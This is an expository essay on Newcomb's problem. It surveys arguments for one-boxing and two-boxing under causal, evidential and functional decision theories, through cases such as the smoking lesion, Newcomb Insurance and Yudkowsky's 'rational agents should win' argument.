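Another argument for taking both boxes appeals to advice instead of dominance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which a friend helped the Predictor prepare the boxes and knows what is in the opaque one. She wants you to get as much money as possible, and the two of you have agreed on a secret signal for whether to take one box or both. She will signal "both" if the opaque box is empty, so that you at least get the $1,000, and also if it holds the million, so that you get $1,001,000. Since you know what she would signal without looking, you could follow her advice even if there were no such friend.

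Usually you can't know what a better-informed friend would advise. Spencer and Wells describe three boxes. The middle one holds $9, and one of the outer two holds $10 while the other is empty, but you don't know which one has the $10. A friend who could see inside would tell you to take the $10, but since you don't know where it is, you should take the $9. You have to rely on your limited information because you don't know which act is best in light of all the facts. Two-boxers say that in Newcomb's problem you do know that taking both boxes is best in light of all the facts, so you have no reason to rely on your limited information.

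An evidentialist can reply that your choice is no longer evidence to the friend, who has seen the contents, but is still evidence to you. People who do as the friend signals nearly always leave with $1,000. On this view, you should act on the evidence you have, even if you know that more evidence would change your mind.

That reply has an odd consequence. Suppose the Predictor threatens to show an evidentialist what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, since her choice no longer gives her any evidence about what is inside. If the Predictor foresaw this with 99 percent accuracy, refusing to pay is worth $11,000 by EDT's calculation. Paying and then taking one box is worth $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000. So under EDT she should pay $100,000 to avoid learning something she could learn for free. A causal decision theorist would keep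 her money and take both boxes whether or not she saw inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

This is awkward for EDT, but how awkward depends on your existing view. A committed one-boxer already gives up a certain $1,000 because doing so is evidence that she will get the million, and she may see paying the $100,000 as the same policy at a higher price. The example should carry more weight with undecided people, since most of us would be surprised to find ourselves paying to avoid information.

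### Can your choice make a difference to the contents?

Few philosophers deny that the Predictor has already filled the boxes. Some one-boxers suggest that if the Predictor works by simulating you in detail, you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, your choice comes before the real boxes are filled and influences their contents. A causal decision theorist can accept this, and would also take one box if they thought it likely enough that they were the simulation. The standard problem excludes this possibility by stipulating that you start to deliberate only after the Predictor has finished.

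Terence Horgan, who defended one-boxing in 1981, objected to how causal theorists understand "what would happen if". Suppose you took both boxes and got $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear either of these sentences as true:

- If you had taken one box, the Predictor would have forecast that, so you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the Predictor would still have forecast two, so you would have got nothing.

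The million-dollar sentence is a *backtracking* conditional, because it reasons back from your act to what must have led up to it. Backtracking is common in ordinary speech. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He went to bed at midnight and got up at 8, and he can truthfully say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. Horgan argued that the backtracking reading is appropriate in Newcomb's problem, and on that reading you would have been rich if you had taken one box.

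Causal theorists answer that backtracking conditionals can help you work out what must have happened but mislead you about what to do. Suppose a man who usually sleeps eight hours goes to bed at midnight and wakes at 6. Getting up now will not give him the two hours of sleep he missed. He should treat his bedtime as fixed when deciding whether to get up, and you should treat the contents of the box the same way. This seems right about the sleeper, although a one-boxer can point out that the sleeper remembers when he went to bed, whereas you don't know what is in the box. *Two-boxing is irrational* favors taking one box but does not contest the point. It lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate the reading they want, so the disagreement becomes whether conditionals read that way should guide your choice.

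Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that CDT itself favours one box, a less common position. His model includes the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause your act, and these can also cause the prediction. The usual answer is that whatever the Predictor examined is already in the past, so you can no longer change it. You might wish you had arrived with different intentions, but that is a reason to prepare for the problem in advance. Functional decision theorists accept that your physical act does not influence the contents, but say you are choosing the output of a procedure the Predictor has modelled.

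### Is the extra $1,000 always available?

People who deny that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more usually have a perfect Predictor in mind. If the prediction is certain to be right, they say, nobody gets $1,001,000 or nothing, so the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel answers that someone who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both, because the other box held $1,000.

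Each side can also appeal to continuity. By CDT's calculation, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more at every accuracy below 100 percent, so it would be strange for that advantage to disappear at exactly 100 percent. One-boxers argue that if you should obviously take one box when the Predictor is certain to be right, it would be strange for an error rate of one in a billion to reverse that.

### Which kind of independence matters?

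Evidentialists reject (4). They agree that dominance needs a restriction, but they think the states must be *probabilistically* independent of your act, and the contents of the opaque box are not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes each camp as accusing the other of a mistake like the student's. Evidentialists say a two-boxer, like the student, imagines a reward that his own choice makes very unlikely. Causal theorists reply that the student's choice changes his result, whereas yours doesn't change what is in the box.

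The student's case can't settle this, because studying is both a sign that he will pass and a cause of his passing. We need a case in which an act is a sign of something bad but doesn't cause it. One example is a world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a single gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking.

Evidentialists also claim an advantage in clarity. Probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while philosophers have argued about causation for centuries, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce anticipated this worry and wrote their theories so that people with different accounts of causation could use them. To apply these theories, you have to judge which things your act can influence, but you don't need a theory of causation. Newcomb's problem stipulates that your choice can't change what is in the boxes.

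Some two-boxers reject (4) too. Spencer and Wells ask you to imagine a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. You get an extra $5 for pressing with your right hand. A predictor who wants to frustrate you has put the $100 in the box connected to the button she expected you not to press, but she has scanned only half your brain. She is right 90 percent of the time about people who press with their right hand and 50 percent about people who press with their left.

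Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing it with your left, so (4) rules out using your left hand. But people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand and that (4) is false. Many decision theorists consider (4) beyond question and would presumably insist on the right hand, but that is hard to defend when people who use their left hand average $35 more.

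Spencer and Wells replace (4) with a principle about guidance. On this principle, if you can know which act would in fact have the best result, and would still know it on the supposition that you were going to perform that act, you should choose it. In Newcomb's problem you can know this about taking both boxes. With the buttons you can't, because the best act is to use your right hand to press the button with the money behind it, and as soon as you settle on a button you have reason to think that the money is behind the other one. Considering what the friend who sees inside would signal gives the same results. With the buttons, she might signal "right hand, white" or "right hand, black", and you can't tell in advance which.

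A harder case for all these arguments comes from *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition, P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not P is true. But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2, and everything she does has causes in the distant past, P is true and she is certain to win $1. The guidance principle is no help here, at least if we hold the past fixed when asking what would have happened. She can know that Bet 1 is better and still know it as she loses $1. A friend who knew whether P was true would also signal "Bet 1"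 every time.

Two-boxers can answer Suzie's case with Spencer and Wells's requirement that every state in a decision table be compatible with every act. P is not compatible with taking Bet 1, because nobody can take Bet 1 in a world whose past causes her to take Bet 2, so nobody can win the $10. The table for Newcomb's problem meets the requirement, because an ordinary Predictor makes mistakes and somebody could take both boxes and find the million. But if the Predictor could not possibly be wrong, as opposed to merely never being wrong, nobody could get the $1,001,000, and the dominance argument would not apply. A two-boxer who gives this answer must then explain why the bare possibility of an error, however small, is enough to make two boxes the right choice.

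## The evidential argument for taking one box

Evidentialists think that two-boxers ignore some of their evidence. When you estimate how likely something is, you should normally use everything you know. If you took only the opaque box, you would know that you had, and with a 99 percent accurate Predictor this makes it 99 percent likely that the million is inside. Causal theorists accept that figure but deny that it is a reason to take one box.

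Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but don't think Newcomb's problem refutes it. When working out how much you would get by taking one box, it seems natural to consider only the possibilities in which you do so, and in nearly all of those the box contains the million. It can also seem natural to hold fixed whatever you can't influence. Since people can see the problem either way, both camps have looked for other cases in which the rival theory gives advice that almost nobody would accept.

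### Four defenders and their reasons

Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers foreseeably end up with more money. His *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) advises thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. Ahmed thinks that a theory of choice can do without causation, and that the burden is on causal theorists to find a case in which causal knowledge leads to better decisions. He had already defended evidential decision theory at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Wolfgang Schwarz, who discussed that book on his blog, favours causal decision theory but shares Ahmed's distrust of metaphysics and his view that people making decisions should see themselves as part of the natural world.

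Terence Horgan argued for one-boxing differently, using a backtracking reading of "if you had taken one box". Paul Horwich defended one-boxing in a 1987 book about asymmetries in time. Ahmed also takes from Horwich the idea that you can't apply a decision theory without knowing your own beliefs and desires. This idea is important in the smoking case below.

Huw Price argued in 1992 that if you believe the contents of the box depend evidentially on your choice, you must also believe that they depend on it causally, whatever the story stipulates. If so, EDT and CDT can't disagree about the boxes. In 1986 Price had tried to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes, but by 2012 he and Ahmed were arguing that taking one box is rational if everyone can see that one-boxers do better on average.

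### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion, a case in which smoking is harmless but a single gene causes both smoking and cancer. You know about the gene, would mildly enjoy smoking, and very much want to avoid cancer.

Suppose that 500 people in every 1,000 carry the gene. Of the carriers, 410 smoke, and of the other 500 people, 90 smoke. Carriers have a 90 percent chance of cancer and everyone else has a 10 percent chance, whether or not they smoke. It follows that 378 of the 500 smokers get cancer (75.6 percent), compared with 122 of the 500 non-smokers (24.4 percent). If the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to you and cancer is worth −1,000, a simple application of EDT gives:

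V(smoke) = 10 − 0.756 × 1,000 = −746

V(don't smoke) = −0.244 × 1,000 = −244

Under CDT, you use your probability of having the gene, which your choice does not affect. If that probability is one half, your risk of cancer is 50 percent whether or not you smoke. Smoking is then worth −490 and not smoking −500, so under CDT you should smoke.

EDT therefore seems to forbid a harmless pleasure because it is a bad sign. Schwarz notes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that almost everyone considers this bad advice. The objection is especially awkward for one-boxers, because giving up the cigarette looks much like giving up the $1,000. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) want a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

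### The tickle defence

Evidentialists usually reply by asking how the gene makes people smoke. The most plausible answer is that it gives them a craving, and you can tell whether you have a craving. Suppose that 450 of the 500 carriers have it, as do 50 of the other 500 people. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, and so do one in ten people without it. These figures produce the same totals as before, but the correlation disappears once you separate people by craving:

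| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| People with the craving | 82% | 82% |
| People without the craving | 18% | 18% |

If you notice the craving, you should already put your chance of cancer at 82 percent. Smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene, so EDT values smoking at −810 and not smoking at −820. EDT therefore implies that you should smoke, as CDT does. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, where a "tickle" is any feeling that reliably indicates the hidden cause.

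The defence assumes that the gene works through your desires and that you know what they are. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen challenged the first assumption by imagining a gene that also affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed replies that your real choice is then between not smoking and *trying* to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees.

Schwarz is more worried about self-knowledge. EDT tells you to maximise expected value given the beliefs and desires you actually have, and you could do that without knowing what they are. Many psychological theories claim that unconscious desires drive much of what we do. Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal the desire, since deciding to smoke makes you confident that you will smoke. Schwarz answers that the desire would be revealed too late. If you are certain that you will smoke, you have already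 decided, and if you are not yet certain, learning that you will smoke would still be bad news.

Schwarz also offers a revised case in which the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. All of them smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you have only a mild preference for smoking. Not smoking would show that you lack the gene, so under EDT you shouldn't smoke.

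Schwarz isn't certain the case is coherent. It is at least very strange, because you would have to be unable to tell whether you had a desire you would risk your life to satisfy. The tickle defence therefore seems to work for ordinary medical examples, but that may not be enough for someone who claims EDT is correct in every possible case.

### Would the same defence make EDT take both boxes?

If knowing your own mind removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, it might also remove the one between your choice and the million, as Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s. The Predictor must rely on something that influences your choice, and Eells thought that in a rational person this influence works through beliefs and desires. Once you know what yours are, knowledge Eells called a metatickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction. EDT then favours taking both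 boxes, because doing so gets you $1,000 more.

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its formula, also wanted to avoid one-boxing. In 1981 he argued that you act on the beliefs and desires you have at the end of deliberation, and that once you know these, your act adds no information. In the 1983 edition of his book he added a requirement that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best supposing you have settled on it. One-boxing fails this test because, once you have settled on one box, the prediction is already in place and switching to both would gain you $1,000. By his last book, in 2004, Jeffrey had concluded that Newcomb problems aren't really decision problems.

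Neither Eells's 1981 argument nor Jeffrey's describes how deliberation gets you to the point where the correlation has gone. Brian Skyrms built a model of the process, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains and revises. In Skyrms's model, you become more confident that you will do whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Let the gap be the probability of the million given that you take one box, minus its probability given that you take both. One box is ahead when

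gap × $1,000,000 > $1,000

and therefore when the gap is more than 0.001.

If the gap never changes, you end up taking one box. To represent the metatickle, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as you become certain of either choice. Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.2 × r × (1 − r), where r is again the probability you give to taking one box. At r = 0.5 the gap is 0.8, so you start moving towards one box. When r reaches about 0.9997, the gap is down to 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If r rose further, taking both boxes would look better and r would fall back, so you stay there, almost certain that you will take one box. You end up certain of taking both boxes only if you were almost certain of it to begin with.

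Eells answered with a model in which people feel an increasing urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that urgency is a trait of the person and has no place in EDT, and that it isn't clear it would lead to taking both boxes. He proposes a simpler change, in which the gap keeps shrinking as you learn more about your attitudes, even while the two acts have equal value. You may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001 you start moving towards two, and you end up certain that you will take both.

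This result depends on deliberation removing nearly all the correlation. With the usual prizes and an initial gap of 0.8, deliberation has to remove more than 99.8 percent of it. Huttegger accepts that this may not happen if an agent believes the Predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can learn by introspection. He thinks such an agent lacks "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and the decision rule she endorses is affecting her choice. He doesn't call her irrational, and his models allow her to take one box.

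The standard problem seems to put everyone in her position, since it stipulates that nothing you know about yourself changes how accurate you should expect the Predictor to be. Once you know that you have a craving to smoke, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene, but your choice of boxes is still evidence about the prediction even after you know what you want. An evidentialist can therefore recommend both smoking and one-boxing, as Ahmed does.

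Another of Schwarz's cases helps to show why. You have just taken a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes. A man offers you $10 in a transparent box and an opaque box that may contain $1,000, with any winnings going to your favourite charity. He explains that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box only if you left the $10 then. You know exactly what you want, and you wanted the same thing yesterday, but you don't know what you concluded then. Your best evidence is what you conclude today.

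Some philosophers would rule out such evidence. Frank Ramsey held that a choice can't be evidence to you about the past while you are making it. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes. The best argument Ahmed could find for this view involves a gambling addict. Her long record of giving in is evidence that she will gamble but not a reason to gamble, so perhaps she should set such evidence aside while deciding. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be insensitive to her record. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, also finds Ramsey's restriction unmotivated. Without it, EDT still recommends taking only one box.

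### Ahmed's sequences of choices

Ahmed also attacks CDT directly. Two-boxers often appeal to the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would have made you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates the version for sequences.

His example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the Predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing, but before you see what is inside, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The possible totals are:

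| | The Predictor forecast one-boxing | The Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal decision theorist who trusts the Predictor knows in advance that she will bet "right" when the time comes. If she thinks the Predictor forecast one-boxing, she should take one box, because taking two would lose her the bet. If she thinks it forecast two-boxing, she should take two. But in each case, making the opposite choice of boxes and betting "wrong" would have given her $50 more, whichever forecast was made.

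An evidentialist would also take one box, bet "right" and expect $125, so the example doesn't show that CDT costs money. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't defend two-boxing with a principle whose natural extension their theory violates.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, answers that the principle applies only to the choice you are making now. When you choose a box, you don't control your later bet, so you should treat your future self like another person. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who betray each other would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could have brought that about alone. Schwarz accepts the surprising consequence that what you should do may depend on whether you make the two choices together or one after the other, even if you learn nothing in between.

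In Psycho Insurance, Ahmed tries to show that CDT can lead to a guaranteed loss. You can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if the Predictor expected you to press and gains $1 if not. You can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

| | The Predictor expected you to press | The Predictor expected you not to press |
|---|---|---|
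| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Pressing without betting gives −$1 or $1. Ahmed assumes that you will take the bet. On that assumption, pressing has the higher causal expected value if you think the Predictor probably expected you to press. But if you press and bet, you lose 50 cents for certain, when you could have done nothing and lost nothing. Philosophers call such a series of individually acceptable bets a diachronic Dutch book.

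Schwarz replies that your estimate of the forecast should change as you deliberate. Suppose you start 70 percent sure that the Predictor expected you to press. As you become convinced that you won't press, you should also become convinced that the Predictor foresaw this. Not pressing is then a stable choice, because on your new beliefs it earns 50 cents and pressing would lose 50 cents. Pressing may be stable too, because if you are sure you will press, you expect to lose $1.50 by not pressing. Schwarz favours a version of CDT on which you should choose the best stable option, which in this case is not pressing.

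His answer works for his own version of CDT, but more permissive versions, which allow any stable choice, may allow the guaranteed loss. Schwarz suggests that even these might avoid it, because if you didn't press the button while still convinced that the Predictor had expected you to, you would turn down the bet and lose nothing, so pressing would not be stable. He doesn't think this is obviously right, and he takes the case as a reason to prefer his own version. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) continues this line of argument with a single choice in which someone who follows CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a diachronic Dutch book.

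EDT can lose out over a sequence as well. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which you see the result of a fair coin toss and announce "Up" or "Down". An opponent who has accurately predicted your strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Your payoffs are:

| | Opponent guesses heads | Opponent guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say "Up" | 40 | 400 |
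| Heads, you say "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say "Down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, everyone should say "Up". If it lands tails, EDT favours "Down", because your opponent will have foreseen this and will guess tails, giving you 44. If you said "Up" on tails as well, your announcement would reveal nothing and your opponent would guess at random, so you would average 34 on tails. An evidentialist's announcements always reveal the coin, so she never gets the 400 and averages 42 over many games. Followers of Gallow's version of CDT say "Up" both times and average 127.

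Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings as an argument for EDT. This is a serious problem for Ahmed, whose case for one-boxing relies mainly on that argument. Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If you cut the 400 to anything below 60, followers of EDT win more on average, although the change doesn't affect what either theory favours when the coin lands tails, the only case where they differ.

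### Paying for a less reliable warning

Lewis accused evidentialists of managing the news. In an existing example, an evidentialist pays the Predictor not to show her what is in the opaque box. Isaacs and Levinstein think this example is fairly mild, because she is paying to stop her later self from making a choice she now wants to avoid. They offer a case in which the payment has no such purpose.

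Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, they will torture John, and if it landed heads, they will release him unharmed. While he waits, John sees a light flash in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first round, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

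Paying can't affect the coin, so John obviously shouldn't pay. Under EDT he should. To see why, imagine 1,000 prisoners in his situation, of whom the kidnappers will torture 500:

| | Red flashes seen by prisoners who will be tortured | Red flashes seen by prisoners who will go free | Share seen by those who will be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

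Paying adds 45 red flashes to each group, which makes a red flash a less reliable sign of torture. If John pays, that is evidence that he is someone who pays on seeing red, so his own red flash is slightly weaker evidence of torture. By EDT's calculation, paying lowers his probability of torture from 90 to 86.7 percent, which is easily worth a dollar or two. But the kidnappers torture payers and non-payers equally often, and payers lose their money.

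The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the evidence comes from what John actually chooses, and no prior feeling can substitute for that. John only has to know that he would act the same way twice, so the case doesn't need an exotic Predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein say that a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike could replace the memory loss. They consider the case stronger than an earlier one called XOR blackmail, which needs a predictor.

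Some philosophers can reject the argument from the original version because they hold that evidence about where you are in time can't change your beliefs about what the world is like. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and payers and non-payers who see red at least once are equally likely to face torture. Most specialists reject the view, but Isaacs and Levinstein can make their argument without assuming it is false. They make one of the two flashes bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two look the same. The figures of 90 and 86.7 percent then follow on all the major theories of such evidence.

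Ahmed argued in 2021 that a theory recommends burying your head in the sand only if it tells you to manipulate your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think all is well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't do that, but they think paying is foolish whether or not it counts as burying your head in the sand. Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement would probably stop John from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of such requirements, partly because in some decisions no act meets them.

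An evidentialist could also ask John to decide, before the first flash, what he will do if he sees red. His probability of torture is then one half whichever policy he adopts, so even under EDT he should choose not to pay. But to keep to that policy he would have to ignore the red light once he had seen it, which violates the rule that the argument for one-boxing began with, that you should use all your evidence.

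## Yudkowsky's argument that rational agents should win

The prisoner who pays for a less reliable warning is a problem for EDT, but not for every one-boxer. You can reject EDT and still be impressed that one-boxers end up much richer. Eliezer Yudkowsky based his 2008 blog essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on that fact. In his version, the Predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right in all 100 observed cases. Every two-boxer so far has left with $1,000 and every one-boxer with $1,000,000.

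Yudkowsky's basic principle is that "Rational agents should WIN". By winning he means getting whatever you care about, which may include other people's happiness or the distant future. The essay is informal, but its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who take one box end up with far more money than people who take both.
2. The Predictor responds only to the choice it expects, and not to the reasoning behind it.
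3. So one-boxers owe their million to their choice alone, and a two-boxer who envies them envies nothing but that choice.
4. A rational agent never envies anyone a mere choice, because she could make the same choice herself.

It follows that taking both boxes isn't rational, and you should give up any rule that recommends it. Under premise (4), you may envy people their genes or their cheerful temperament, since you can't acquire those by deciding to. But if you envy only what somebody did, Yudkowsky advises doing it too.

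Yudkowsky expects a causal decision theorist to object that one-boxers must believe they can affect a box Omega has already filled. He answers that you can just take one box without believing this. For Yudkowsky, a decision rule is only worth keeping if it wins. He would therefore find out which agents get the most money and work out from that what is reasonable, rather than follow the usual order of defining a reasonable choice first and then asking whether reasonable people get the money.

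Yudkowsky also suspects that two-boxing is easy to defend when no real money is involved. Suppose your daughter has a disease that is usually fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20 percent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 percent chance. If the Predictor is 99 percent accurate, serum cures about 94 percent of one-boxers' daughters and about 21 percent of two-boxers' daughters. Yudkowsky suggests that if you would then wish one-boxing were the reasonable choice, you should revise your idea of what is reasonable. A two-boxer can answer that taking both boxes still gives her daughter a better chance, whatever the opaque box contains. The example shows how much the dispute could matter, but it doesn't add a new reason for either choice.

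Yudkowsky called the essay "not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory". He thought such a criticism would take a book or a doctoral thesis. He accepted that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find, and that the hard part is producing a mathematical theory that favours one box without giving absurd advice elsewhere. He said he had worked out such a theory but wrote too slowly to publish it, and it appeared only later.

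### Lewis's reply to an older taunt

One-boxers had been making the first point for decades. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reports that they sometimes taunted two-boxers with the question in his title. He replies that two-boxers never had the chance to be rich. There was no million in front of them when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had concluded three years earlier that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis prefers to say that the Predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is there before anyone acts irrationally.

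He then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this moral as well. Could a predictor also make sure that followers of EDT end up poor, and know in advance that they will? Suppose the Predictor announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT rules out. There are three possibilities:

- If EDT rules out one-boxing, taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT favours it after all.
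- If EDT rules out two-boxing, then taking both boxes is excellent evidence of the million, so EDT favours that.
- If EDT ranks the two choices equally, it rules out neither and the Predictor never leaves a million. But then two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so the choices are not equal.

All three are contradictory, so nobody could set this problem. A causal decision theorist can know, as she chooses, that the Predictor has already richly rewarded the choice she considers irrational. An evidential decision theorist can't be in that position, because EDT would recommend any choice she knew had been rewarded this way.

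Lewis concludes, with regret, that the argument is a standoff, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the two-boxers' poverty proves anything, and both positions are consistent. Adam Bales similarly argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is correct.

### Rachel and Irene

Yudkowsky's essay quotes a more detailed reply from Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. Joyce replaces the boxes with a psychologist who stops you on a Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, the psychologist put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse. In Joyce's example, Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not.

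When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel says that she is the type who takes the money. She and the psychologist both knew this, so she was never going to get more than $1,000. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does but denies that this shows Irene chose well. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". If Rachel had Irene's $1,000,000, she would take the $1,000 as well and have $1,001,000.

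Yudkowsky isn't satisfied, because the psychologist cared only about whether Rachel would refuse, not about her character in general. Being "the refusing type" therefore just means being disposed to refuse, and Yudkowsky thinks someone who envies that disposition is envying a choice.

Rachel can reply that "do the act you envy" is bad advice on Monday, because her account is almost certainly empty and copying Irene would lose her the $1,000 too. She envies the disposition Irene had on Friday, when it could still affect the psychologist. Yudkowsky would answer that if she refused the $1,000 on Monday, the psychologist would almost certainly have foreseen it. Rachel and Yudkowsky agree about what happened on both days but disagree about whether Irene's million counts as a result of her choosing well.

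### Does the Predictor reward irrationality?

Lewis's phrase about riches for the irrational can suggest that the Predictor is biased against good reasoning. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining a being that really is biased. It pays only people who describe their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically. Anyone who picks the same option for a better reason gets nothing. Good reasoners would do badly, and they shouldn't be blamed for it.

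Yudkowsky argues that the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is different because it rewards a choice, whatever reasoning led to it. Suppose an agent always picks the option that comes last alphabetically, and he describes his options as "both boxes" and "one box". He takes one box, and the Predictor, foreseeing this, gives him the million. It gives the same amount to an evidentialist who takes one box and to a causal decision theorist who does so on a whim.

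Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes this a general condition on fair tests. A problem is *theory-extensional* if the rewards don't essentially depend on which decision theory you use, and Newcomb's problem meets the condition. He compares unfair problems to a trial in which somebody poisons every patient who takes a new flu drug. The patients on the placebo do better, but that doesn't show that the drug is ineffective. Greene thinks it is false that the Predictor pays people for being irrational. He reads Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, as making the milder claim that the Predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, which they happen to consider irrational.

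On that reading, both sides accept premise (2). But a game that favors no way of reasoning can still give people very different opportunities.

### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells gives an example, Bluecomb, in which the opportunities are clearly unequal. An observer has looked at your eyes and put the million in the opaque box only if they seemed to be blue. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. One-boxers will be much richer on average because of their eye color, even though every blue-eyed one-boxer has given up $1,000 by not taking both boxes.

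Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for a similar reason. Suppose the Predictor scans brains for a property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. People with the property usually have a million on offer, and others usually don't. One-boxers would then be richer because of the property, not because they make better decisions.

The comparison is good but not exact. If a green-eyed person adopted a firm policy of one-boxing, the observer would still leave her box empty, and she would lose $1,000 every time. But a two-boxer who adopted that policy before the brain scan would probably become rich. Yudkowsky could therefore treat eye colour like the genes that you may reasonably envy, and the neural property as part of how a person makes this choice. Wells can answer that the policy must be adopted before the scan, while the choice comes afterwards.

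Yudkowsky warns against carrying talk of unfair advantages too far. If the task is to decide whether to jump off a cliff, you shouldn't say that people who stay at the top had the advantage of not being jumpers. This is a fair warning, but jumping causes the fall, so causal decision theorists can explain what is wrong with it. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, gives an example that pulls the other way. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but you won't become rich by buying a first-class ticket. (An evidentialist can agree, because you already know your bank balance and the ticket tells you nothing new about it.)

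You could try to make the comparison fair by giving both players the same boxes. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores this in a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. If the Predictor is 90 percent accurate, a two-boxer who plays many times will find the opaque box full one time in ten. A one-boxer given the same series of boxes would find it empty nine times in ten, but this means the Predictor would be wrong about her nine times in ten. As Erica says of a similar game, it isn't obviously fair to compare someone who is predictable with someone who isn't.

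Chloe eventually stops trying to equalise the boxes and compares how much of the available money each player takes. On average, a two-boxer has $101,000 available and takes all of it, while a one-boxer has $901,000 available and leaves $1,000 behind. Chloe concludes that rational people are good at creating wealth but may still end up poorer than someone who started with more.

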